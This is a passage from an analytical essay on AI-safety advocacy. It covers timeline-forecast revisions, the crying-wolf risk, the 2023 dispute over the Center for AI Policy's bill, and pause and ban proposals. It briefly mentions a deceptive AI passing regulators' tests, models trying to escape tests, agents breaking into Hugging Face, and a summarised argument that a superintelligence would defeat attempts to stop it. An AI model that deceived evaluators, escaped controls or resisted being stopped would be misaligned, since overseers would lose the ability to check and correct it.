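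Leicht thought advocates should have concentrated on government institutes that test models, because these attract less opposition and can earn trust before a crisis. But politics affected these institutes too. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, dropping "safety" from the title. Leicht's advice also assumes that risks will grow fairly smoothly, with visible smaller harms along the way. Leicht says advocates who believed that 2023 and 2024 were their only chance erred, if anything, by not pushing hard enough.

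*AI pause the case for ASAP* disputes a related idea, that the public will tolerate only a limited amount of pausing and that advocates should save it for the moment of greatest danger. The post argues that governments and companies cannot stop development as soon as they decide to, because slowing down takes time. If so, anyone who plans to wait until just before the danger could easily act too late.

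### How the AI 2027 forecasts moved

The scenario *AI 2027* is the best-known dated warning, and its authors have recorded their changes of mind in unusual detail. The table uses AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* for forecasts up to January 2026 and later updates for the rest. Here AGI means TED-AI, an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, although some older forecasts used looser definitions.

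| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the team) | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the team) |

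When *AI 2027* came out, neither author's median forecast was 2027. That year was Kokotajlo's mode, the single year he thought most likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a member of the team, suggested treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

These qualifications got lost in the press coverage. When the authors published a new model at the end of 2025, The Guardian reported that a leading expert had pushed back the date of the "possible destruction of humanity". The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median, and had presented Lifland's later dates as Kokotajlo's. Both mistakes exaggerated the change, but in nine months Kokotajlo's forecast had still moved about two and a half years later, and Lifland's about three and a half.

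The dates then started to move back. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, the rapid takeoff the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median for full coding automation about a year and a half earlier, because AI coding agents had improved faster than expected. By August, Lifland and colleagues put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

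The November revision was much sharper. METR's report implied that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. On this measure, people whom critics had accused of exaggerating had been too cautious.

A forecaster who follows the evidence should sometimes move a predicted date earlier and sometimes later. But an official who heard "2027" in 2025, "2030" in January 2026 and "2027" again in November might reasonably wonder how much to rely on any of the dates. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are changing their minds too quickly again. He notes that METR's work on the automation of AI research does not show how fast AI will become superhuman at everything else.

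In 2018, Kokotajlo's implied median date for powerful AI was about 2070, and in 2021 Lifland's was 2060, so their longer record does not suggest a habit of raising false alarms. If powerful AI arrives anywhere near the dates they now expect, their worst errors were the forecasts that put it too late.

### Anthropic's eighteen months

On 31 October 2024, in Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation*, the company urged governments to act within 18 months because the window for preventing risks was "closing fast". That period ended on 30 April 2026, by which time governments had done part of what Anthropic wanted:

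| What Anthropic asked for | Position at the end of April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety policies and the results of risk evaluations | California required published safety frameworks, and New York had passed a law that was not yet in force |
| Someone must be able to verify what companies publish | California could seek penalties for violations but required no outside audit |
| Rules must encourage policies strong enough to prevent a catastrophe | The EU imposed duties on the most capable models but could not yet enforce them, while California let companies choose their own thresholds |
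| Ideally, the United States acts at the federal level | Congress had passed no such law |

No AI catastrophe had happened either. That does not refute Anthropic, which had set a deadline for governments, not predicted a disaster on a particular date. The deadline is hard to test, though, because Anthropic never explained what would become impossible after the 18 months. Two months later Amodei wrote that governments' early steps were "at least a year out of step" with AI. Someone already suspicious of urgent deadlines could see this as moving the deadline.

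In late 2023 Anthropic warned that frontier models might pose real risks in cybersecurity, and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, within two to three years. The cybersecurity warning came true on time, as shown first by an espionage campaign that used Claude and then by Mythos Preview. The weapons warning is unsettled, and in June 2026 Amodei still wrote that biological risks "may soon follow".

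Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview in the month when the 18 months ran out. Just Security welcomed the decision but found it alarming that a government had to depend on a company's goodwill instead of the law. Reports soon followed that unauthorised users had gained access to the model anyway.

Anthropic also predicted powerful AI by early 2027, a date that will soon be tested. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at only about 6%. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had been more precise and had included milestones that people could check earlier.

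### Whether people stopped listening

Years of warnings do not seem to have worn out the public. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was still 50% in 2025. In October 2026, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* found that 64% of US adults held this view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

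Polls also show no sign that fear of an AI catastrophe has faded. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*. The questions differ too much for these figures to show a 12-point rise.

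These polls can't show that the warnings caused the concern. The public had also seen real incidents by then, and many people worry more about jobs than extinction. People can also be concerned about AI without treating it as a priority. *AI 2027* predicted that public attention to AI would increase. Its writers later called this their biggest predictive error because the survey they had chosen as a measure showed no increase, although AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier.

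Officials are a better test of the argument, and at least one reacted in line with it. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong", partly because no company had used self-improving AI to leave its rivals behind. Yet the White House intervened within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and by September 2026 Sacks was promoting an accord on superintelligence. Strong evidence overcame the earlier scepticism, but only after months in which the government might have prepared.

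### What false alarms do in other fields

Weather services issue so many warnings that researchers can measure the effect of false ones. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They compared areas by false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed, controlling for other differences between storms and places. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%.

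The evidence from hurricanes is more reassuring. For *Crying Wolf*, Dow and Cutter (1998) surveyed coastal residents after two storms in 1996 that threatened South Carolina but came ashore in North Carolina. The false alarms had little effect on most people's decisions about whether to evacuate the next time. Residents relied on many sources of information and seemed to understand that a storm can change course.

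In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. A computer recommended when to salt, and its rate of false alarms varied between groups. Both very high and very low rates led to worse decisions, and slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

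The worst harm may come when a government acts on a false alarm. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at a US Army base, the American government vaccinated about 45 million people against a pandemic that never came. It stopped the programme when doctors linked the vaccine to rare cases of paralysis, and the director of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. Anthropic similarly fears that people will come to associate necessary AI safety rules with burdensome or illogical ones.

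Taken together, these studies make the crying-wolf effect plausible but not inevitable, and their findings apply imperfectly to AI. A tornado warning comes from one agency, covers less than an hour, and requires little more than taking shelter. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree, may take decades to check, and often call for expensive measures. The public may also blame everyone who warned about AI for one person's mistake.

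### What a quiet year proves

Sceptics often exaggerate by saying that people have expected every new technology to end the world. Victorian doctors feared that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s had good reason to fear overhead electric wires, but neither group expected human extinction. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider in case it created a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists overwhelmingly rejected that idea, whereas many leading AI experts do fear that AI could cause human extinction.

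That makes the AI warnings unusual but not necessarily correct, since experts have been badly wrong about other dangers. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve during the 1970s.

AI safety advocates have made fewer failed predictions than their critics suggest. Around the start of 2025, a writer who sympathised with them asked on Twitter for specific forecasts of AI catastrophe that had already proved false, and received none. The request reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them on the writer's side. It did turn up demands for strict rules on models that now look harmless. In 2023, for example, The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed outside audits for models trained with as little as 10^23 operations, a level that Meta's freely available Llama 2 had already passed. The public may not distinguish asking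 for a precaution from predicting a disaster. The writer conceded that if AI able to disempower humanity had not arrived within ten years, critics could fairly say the community had cried wolf.

How much a quiet period should count against a warning depends on the probability the adviser gave. Suppose an official thinks it equally likely that the adviser's figure is right and that there is no danger at all. If nothing happens, the official's confidence in the adviser should fall like this:

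| Chance of disaster the adviser gave | Confidence after one quiet period | Confidence after three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 42% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 9% | 0.1% |

One year without a disaster barely affects the credibility of an adviser who gave a 10% chance of one. But if the adviser gives the same warning every year for ten years and no disaster happens, the official's confidence in the adviser should fall to about 26%.

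A predicted disaster may also fail to happen because the warning worked. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people decided the danger had been imaginary. If AI rules prevent a catastrophe, their supporters may also be accused of having imagined the danger.

### Wording a warning to survive a late arrival

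A warning holds up best if it allows from the start for dangerous AI arriving late. An adviser with the broad timelines that Forethought recommends could tell officials that dangerous AI has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2035. If it had not arrived by the end of 2028, those numbers imply that the chance of arrival by the end of 2035 would fall only from 50% to 44%.

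The adviser should also justify the proposed rule by the lower number, for example by saying "This law is worth having even if the chance is 10%." That remains true if the danger doesn't appear, unlike the claim that the law is needed because the danger is two years away. It also helps to name an ability that people can test for, such as completing a cyberattack without help, and to say in advance which results would make the adviser less worried. If the adviser gives legislators a deadline, they should explain it separately, for example by saying that a law takes three years to come into force.

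Some advocates reply that cautious language never produces urgent political action. They have a point, because an official with five other crises may take "10% by 2028" as a reason to do nothing. A confident date gets attention, but if it turns out to be wrong, it will hurt other advocates as well as those who gave it. The road-salting experiment also suggests that people can act on a probability when they know what a mistake would cost.

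Forecasts have to display their numbers prominently, since reporters and officials tend to drop whatever is in a footnote. *AI 2027* put Kokotajlo's later median in its first footnote, and much of the press treated 2027 as a firm prediction. Similarly, the title of the November 2026 update says the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all", while the text gives TED-AI only about an even chance of arriving before 2028. If 2028 begins without such a system, the forecast could still have been reasonable, but most people will remember the title's claim about 2027.

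## Why people with longer timelines or lower risk estimates objected

Urgent warnings can also lose advocates the trust of their own colleagues. Some people in the AI safety community expected powerful AI later than campaigners for immediate rules did, or thought disaster unlikely, and they resented the campaign's effect on the community. They said so most clearly in August 2023 on the forum LessWrong, after a new advocacy group announced itself there.

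### The launch of the Center for AI Policy

The group was the Center for AI Policy, based in Washington. Its head was Thomas Larsen, a former technical AI safety researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Larsen (2023), in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, described its aim as building a "stop button for AI" inside the US government. The Center had drafted a law that would:

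- create a federal authority to monitor AI hardware and license frontier models
- let that authority shut down frontier development in a clear emergency
- make developers liable for severe harm even if they had not been careless

Many organisations were developing ideas and building influence to use later. The Center for AI Policy wanted to pass a law while politicians were still interested, and to tell them openly that it feared human extinction. It thought governments would probably have to prevent unsafe AI development for several years.

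A model would have come under the authority if it crossed any of several thresholds. Critics objected most to the thresholds of a trillion training tokens, which are short fragments of text, and a 70% score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The Center was confident that its proposals would not impede "the vast majority of AI developers", but readers pointed out that nearly every language model of the previous six months had trained on more than a trillion tokens. One reader searched Hugging Face for Meta's Llama 2 and found 3,276 models, all of which might have needed government review.

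The Center answered that existing models probably could not cause a catastrophe, but that the government needed the power to refuse a model well before one could. It had set the MMLU threshold just above the 68.9% scored by Llama 2, then the best open model, because restricting anything weaker would achieve little when people could use Llama 2 instead. During the discussion, the Center dropped the trillion-token threshold and reworded its claim about who would be affected. It also promised to exempt existing open models and offered a fast exemption for clearly harmless models.

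One commenter argued that any such law would eventually affect most people working with generative AI. If a model becomes dangerous at 10^27 computing operations, and better algorithms halve the computing required each year, a developer would need only about 10^24 operations after ten years. A fixed threshold low enough to cover dangerous models then would also cover many harmless models now. The commenter preferred a threshold that started higher and fell by about half each year, and thought the Center should be open about how many people the law would affect.

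The critics were right about the thresholds. By mid-2024, models that could run on a good laptop had passed 70% on MMLU without causing anything close to a catastrophe. Unless someone had raised the threshold, the authority would have spent much of its time on harmless models. The idea of preparing an emergency power looks more justified in hindsight, since the US government had none in June 2026 and had to improvise against Anthropic.

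### The complaint about the big tent

The most personal comment was more about the LessWrong community than the law. It was almost certainly by 1a3orn, who wrote *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* under that pseudonym. The commenter said LessWrong had been a "big tent" for people with short timelines and high p(doom), people with longer timelines, and people who put the chance of doom at about 0.1% and still thought it worth some work. Others had come because they found intelligence an interesting puzzle or wanted to learn to reason better.

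In the previous few months, 1a3orn wrote, people with short timelines and a high p(doom) had made "a concerted push to get regulations on the board now". The comment made four charges against them:

- They wanted rules that would destroy things other members valued, in order to prevent dangers that many of those members did not believe in. They mentioned side effects almost only to play them down.
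- They spread loaded terms such as "AI proliferation", which brings nuclear weapons to mind.
- They wrote introductions to the subject that were meant to persuade newcomers and did not explain it fairly. The examples included Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time* and an animated video on what authorities say about AI risk.
- They expected everyone else to fall into line. Mowshowitz, for instance, had criticised Jack Clark for wanting too little control over AI.

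1a3orn called the first three "a betrayal of intellectual standards", and was especially bitter because some of the people responsible ran organisations that the community funded or promoted. 1a3orn now expected such organisations to hide the drawbacks of their proposals. People who had never found the arguments convincing would turn to others they considered more honest. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* had already argued that anyone who proposes a rule without looking for its drawbacks, or treats people who raise them as opponents, is doing something close to propaganda.

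The commenter apologised for offering few specific examples, but the thread contained a good one. The Center had said that its law would hardly affect most developers, and had to change the wording after readers checked the claim. One critic called the original claim a lie. Another reader thought it was an honest mistake that the Center would correct if people explained the problem, which is roughly what happened.

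The charge about introductions is stronger where a newcomer might mistake advocacy for a neutral summary than it is for the article in *Time*, since readers expect an opinion piece to argue for something. Both sides also often used loaded language. Critics called people worried about AI risk "doomers," for example.

The Center acknowledged that its lobbying could set back AI policy work, but 1a3orn was asking about harm to people who would have to live under the law. When a reader asked whether one group's decision to lobby might harm everyone else working on AI policy, the Center admitted that it might commit political blunders or make the subject more partisan. It had consulted others before the launch, and some senior people were pessimistic about the project.

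### What the other side replied

One person who replied to 1a3orn had a high p(doom) and a timeline of about 13 years, which they considered rather long by the standards of the time. They cared little about preserving a broad coalition and refused to play down their sincere beliefs just because others feared looking bad. They also felt no duty to coordinate with people whose political work they thought had mostly been harmful, partly because it gave AI companies power and legitimacy. But they agreed that people should speak more for themselves and less for "the AI safety community".

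That principle is a better answer to the demand for loyalty than to the demand for candour. If people should say openly that AI may kill everyone, they should also say openly that a proposed law would burden thousands of hobbyists.

Another participant suspected that the argument over thresholds was partly a substitute for an argument about whether AI doom was a real problem at all. Most critics of the details seemed to doubt that it was, so fixing the details would not win them over, and supporters had a reason to hide the costs. The participant still thought the critics' objections were important and did not want people to start analysing each other's motives. Someone else replied that a badly designed policy is a problem regardless of who points it out.

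Both points are correct. One way to find out what a critic really disputes is to ask whether they would support the law with the right thresholds. Some in the thread clearly would not have supported it even then. One wrote that no story of a language model "of any size whatsoever" taking over had ever made sense to them. 1a3orn largely accepted the diagnosis, and meant the comment about the big tent to describe the real conflict.

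A different defence appeared in 2024, in the discussion of Tabarrok's post. Richard Ngo doubted that people with very different p(doom)s could remain allies, and a user called Orpheus16 replied that people should form alliances around the policies they want. In Orpheus16's experience, members had discouraged others from talking to policymakers or disagreeing with leading figures by appealing to the idea that everyone worried about AI belongs to one camp. Orpheus16 suggested that if a community had first attracted national security officials instead of "Bay Area libertarians", its members might have found it obvious that governments should decide and thought it reckless to involve companies.

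If Orpheus16 is right, the broad coalition was never neutral about regulation, because keeping quiet to preserve unity favoured the existing situation, in which companies made nearly all the decisions. That would not excuse misleading claims by people who broke the silence, but it would mean some friction was unavoidable once anyone proposed a law.

### How the Center ended

Over about two years, the Center's staff met with congressional staff more than 400 times. By the Center's account, three congressional offices accepted edits that made their draft bills better for safety. Congress never passed the licensing law. In 2025 the Center's executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations and warned that the Center would otherwise have to close within 30 days. It closed that year for lack of money.

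One of the Center for AI Policy's last projects was an estimate of what its model law would cost the government and private companies, according to its *AI Policy Weekly #77*. Critics had wanted the Center to examine the costs of its proposals from the beginning.

The closure is weak evidence about whether the law was a good idea. A former staff member blamed it partly on hiring too fast, too little technical expertise and disagreements over direction, which contributed to two founding team members leaving early. The staff member also thought funders set too high a standard for advocacy. Whatever the causes, few donors were willing to keep funding the kind of campaign 1a3orn had objected to.

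### Evidence for the costs to the community

The critics feared worse laws, lower standards of argument, money diverted from long-term research, and the loss of members who disagreed. Someone could reasonably share one of these fears but not the others.

One objection was that acting urgently would produce worse laws. The Center's first draft shows that urgency can lead to a badly aimed proposal, and early rules can backfire in other ways. But that draft never became law, and the laws that states did pass, such as SB 53, have a much higher computing threshold and mostly require disclosure. A flawed first proposal therefore does not necessarily lead to a flawed law.

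**Lower standards of argument.** Nobody has measured standards of argument over time, but one experiment suggests that dramatic writing does little to persuade experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience or training in machine learning and gave each person one of four texts. The texts were an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario of AI in the near future; a calmer account of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy's older warning about several technologies; and a news article that did not mention extinction.

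Readers' opinions barely changed after any of the texts, and they found Russell's excerpt the most plausible. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that advocates must choose between honesty and persuading experts.

The limited evidence available points against the fear that advocacy diverts money from other AI safety work, at least up to 2025. A former staff member at the Center estimated that direct advocacy received about 2.5% of AI safety funding, roughly $20 million of $800 million a year. The true share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%, because funders do not publish all their grants. The Center also counted about three researchers for every advocate in US AI governance. These figures come from people who wanted more money for advocacy, and they do not cover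 the 2026 elections.

The figures also leave part of the complaint untested. They separate only research from advocacy, so they cannot show whether research funding shifted toward bets on short timelines. A research grant can be such a bet if, for example, it pays for tests of current models instead of theory that may take 20 years to become useful.

Leaders of the AI safety community now hold much more alarming views than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security gave a median probability of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future before 2100. Their median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. In a larger 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median p(doom) of 5%, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for a demanding version of AGI.

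These gaps would exist even if nobody had ever left. A reader of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become leaders in AI safety. People who worry about today's AI but don't expect AGI soon often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend such a summit. To find out whether many people had left, someone would have to follow the same members over several years.

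Examples of individual departures are easier to find than the reasons for them. In 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left the research group Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate most work. Erdil had long timelines, and Barnett had criticised strict AI rules. But the founders said the economic benefits of automation attracted them, which is a different motive from annoyance with a lobbying campaign.

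### Whether timelines really divide the camps

1a3orn described the opposing group as having both short timelines and a high p(doom). The two often go together, which makes it hard to tell which influences opinions on regulation more. Individual cases suggest the risk estimate does. Dean Ball thinks superintelligence may come soon, but he doubts it would turn against humanity, and he opposed SB 1047. The person who defended plain speaking against 1a3orn had a high p(doom) but a longer timeline of about 13 years.

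A person's risk estimate alone can decide whether they support a pause. In an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo under Tabarrok's post, Barnett argued that because about 0.7% of people die each year, a one-year pause benefits people now alive only if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points.

| Risk without a pause | Share of the risk that a one-year pause must remove |
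|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 7% |
| 1% | 70% |
| 0.1% | Impossible, since removing all of it would not be enough |

Kokotajlo accepted the 0.7% figure for people who care mainly about those now alive. He thought a pause around the arrival of AGI would lower the risk by at least ten percentage points, and that a one-year pause would have about half the benefit of a ten-year one. Barnett put p(doom) at not much more than 10%, so a reduction that large would have eliminated nearly all the risk he saw. He was open to a one-year pause but doubted the explanations he had heard for how it would help.

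Like Bostrom's threshold, this test does not depend on when AGI arrives. Under its assumptions, big tent members who put the risk at 0.1% should reject a one-year pause even if AGI is arriving next month. They could still support cheap research or a reporting law, since neither has to delay anything.

Field's survey gives broader evidence that beliefs about AI's danger go with opinions about how soon AGI should be built. Respondents tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they might not be able to control. Those who saw it as a tool more often believed that AI would have no goals of its own, that catastrophic risks were overstated and that someone could always switch off a misbehaving system. They also wanted AGI sooner. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement that people can always switch AI off, while those who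 never wanted it built averaged 1.8.

Many respondents held mixed views. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought these risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views, like the people in 1a3orn's big tent who thought a small risk deserved some attention.

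Field suggests that scepticism may come partly from unfamiliarity with the subject. In the survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different aims would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

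Field asked respondents when people should build AGI, not when they expected it, so the study cannot settle the question about timelines. On the closest item, 42% agreed that AGI "is too far away to be worth worrying about". Agreement was closely associated with the other sceptical beliefs, but the statement combines a forecast with a judgement about priorities. Field also did not report asking about regulation or trust in government.

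The best evidence on how perceived risk and trust relate to support for regulation comes from the general public. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI, and people who trusted the government more, were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. People who trusted AI companies or AI itself were less likely to support restrictions. The study tested the effects of risk and trust, but does not show how they compare with the effect of a person's timeline.

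Trust in government also clearly matters to some of the community's sceptics. Ngo distrusted governments' ability to handle alignment, and Barnett cited the danger of totalitarianism and doubts about politicians' incentives as further reasons to oppose very strict controls. Better evidence that AGI was close would not remove those objections, and might strengthen them, because governments would have less time to design good laws.

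A researcher would have to ask the same experts for their timelines, p(doom), trust in government and opinions of several specific laws to find out which belief matters most. Until someone does, most plausibly, people's risk estimates and trust in government mainly determine whether they want strict rules, and their timelines determine how urgently they want them.

### The quarrel over present harms

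Researchers who study the harm AI already does had made some of the same complaints earlier in 2023. An open letter that March called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures. Many specialists in bias, surveillance and working conditions reacted angrily to it. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) sets out each side's grievances and warns that both rely on caricatures.

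The letter's critics thought talk of extinction took money and attention from people AI was already hurting. They accused its supporters of weak science, of ignoring conflicts of interest, and of helping AI companies by making their products sound more impressive. Those worried about extinction answered that the critics dismissed the risk of uncontrollable AI with insults such as "spicy autocorrect" and had no good argument against it. They also resented accusations that their concerns were rooted in racism or eugenics.

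*Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes the likelihood of uncontrollable AI as arguably the main disagreement between the camps, and traces much of their argument over urgency, money and regulation back to it. The two sides also come from different academic traditions. People worried about extinction sometimes went to AI ethics conferences and bluntly asked the speakers why they dismissed the danger. Such bluntness is normal on LessWrong, but the speakers felt interrogated.

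Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that concern about existential risk crowds out concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In their survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, reading about existential risk made people more concerned about it but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms. However, funders and legislators have limited budgets and time, so they may face a trade-off that survey respondents do not.

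Both camps also blame some of the same causes, including competition between companies and a lack of accountability. This is the best argument for them to support some of the same laws. A whistleblower law can protect both an engineer who reports that a model discriminates and one who reports that a model tried to escape. Outside audits, incident reports and liability for harm could also address both camps' concerns, if legislators define the harms broadly enough.

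Other measures help only one side. A limit on the computing power used for training does not address a small program that rejects job applicants unfairly, and a rule against biased hiring does not address a model that escapes from a test. Even a disclosure law can have this problem, since SB 53's narrow definition of an incident excludes most of the harms that AI ethicists study. To win the ethicists' support, lawmakers would have to add duties to such a law that people worried only about extinction might consider a distraction.

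## Halt, slow down or settle for what can pass

People who agree that frontier AI is dangerous and that action is urgent still disagree about what to ask for. Some want governments to ban superintelligence, some want the industry to slow down, and others would accept whatever law a legislature will pass this year. Short timelines mean that a measure has to work soon, but they don't settle the disagreement, because people also have to judge whether each measure would work and whether anyone would adopt it.

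### A subject the community avoided

For years, few people who feared AI proposed slowing it down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, described a community that had spent about 15 years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet considered it too ambitious to stop anyone from building a dangerous one. She could speak only for the people around her, who gave reasons such as these:

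- A slowdown would mostly affect the United States and the most careful companies, so reckless developers would get there first.
- Nobody could coordinate the whole world.
- Criticism would alienate AI developers, who were friends of the community and whose goodwill might be useful.
- Regulators would not understand the technology well enough to control it.

Grace suspected that people also had other motives. Some hoped AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, and some disliked conflict or found the work fascinating.

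Her main complaint was that people who met enormous difficulties in alignment with enthusiasm took difficulties in slowing AI as a reason to drop the subject. She had no firm opinion on any particular measure, though her first guess about whether to try to slow AI was a "strong 'probably'". She also argued that societies often hold back valuable technologies. For example, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

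Such cases show that profit alone doesn't make a technology unstoppable. They are weaker evidence about a race between countries, because no country feared that a rival with a strep vaccine would dominate it. Nuclear weapons, also on Grace's list, are a closer comparison. Treaties have limited their spread, but the major powers have kept theirs. By November 2026 Grace was much firmer and considered too little regulation far more dangerous than too much.

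### The 2023 letter and the kinds of pause

The debate over halting AI development became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Institute said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. No leading company stopped. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and its demands were too modest.

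Six months later, the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI. Many participants had signed the letter, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, the organisers could not find one who would defend a simple six-month pause. The letter had been a compromise between people who wanted different things. Most participants expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so the pause might have changed nothing.

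Apart from those who wanted no pause at all, the participants favoured versions with different purposes:

| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Every company stops for a fixed period | Work resumes where it left off, but with better chips |
| Surgical pause | The leaders stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for as long as their lead lasts | They may not recognise the moment or know how big their lead is |
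| Regulatory pause | Development stops until an agency can check new frontier models | The agency may block almost everything, or a deceptive AI may pass its tests |
| Total stop | Governments forbid frontier development for as long as they can | Other countries may continue, and in time small computers will be powerful enough |

The surgical pause resembles Bostrom's advice to hurry towards AGI and then wait before releasing it. One leading company could carry out a surgical pause alone, but the regulatory pause and the total stop need governments.

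David Manheim, who argued for a regulatory pause, concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. People who thought alignment was going well opposed a pause, and most of those who thought otherwise seemed open to evidence that a particular system was safe. Manheim found this encouraging, because evidence would accumulate. More than three years later, the disagreement remains despite plenty of new evidence. But opinion has moved towards stronger measures, and many people who rejected a pause in 2023 now want some kind of slowdown.

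### Banning superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the best-known case for a ban in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers don't write a modern AI's aims into it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system behaves well in training, without understanding what they have made.
2. A system produced this way will probably end up with aims its makers did not intend, even if it behaves well while it is weak.
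3. A superintelligence with such aims would use the resources that people need to live, and would defeat any attempt to stop it.
4. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over. The first real test of their methods therefore comes when a failure would kill everyone.

If this is right, slowing down only postpones the disaster unless researchers use the extra time to find a very different method. A national law isn't enough either, because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone.

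Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both writers work, turned the demand into a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that agreed to:

- prohibit training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22
- put any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s where inspectors can monitor it
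- forbid research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect
- leave people free to use existing AI systems

The limit on training is very strict: DeepSeek used about three times as much computing as it allows to train R1's base model. Even so, if training methods improve at the rate Erdil and Besiroglu estimated, in about five years developers could do with 10^24 operations what takes 10^26 today. That is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they would find it much harder to stop a few people from testing a better training method on a small number of chips.

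The argument is weakest where it moves from "probably" to near certainty. Training clearly produces behaviour developers never intended, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed, but this could happen whether alignment is hopeless or developers find such faults in time to fix them. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel considers the book's thesis "extremely incorrect" (Goertzel, 2026, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*). Someone who puts the risk at 20% could still support the treaty, but would have to weigh the benefits it delays, which hardly matter to someone who is sure of disaster.

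The treaty's drafters acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. Enforcement is another obstacle. In a 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Many readers took this as a call for violence. His defenders answered that he meant states enforcing a treaty, as they do with nuclear weapons, though some agreed that it was important to face the risk of nuclear war. According to Astral Codex Ten, a total stop might last a few decades at most.

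### Slowing down without stopping

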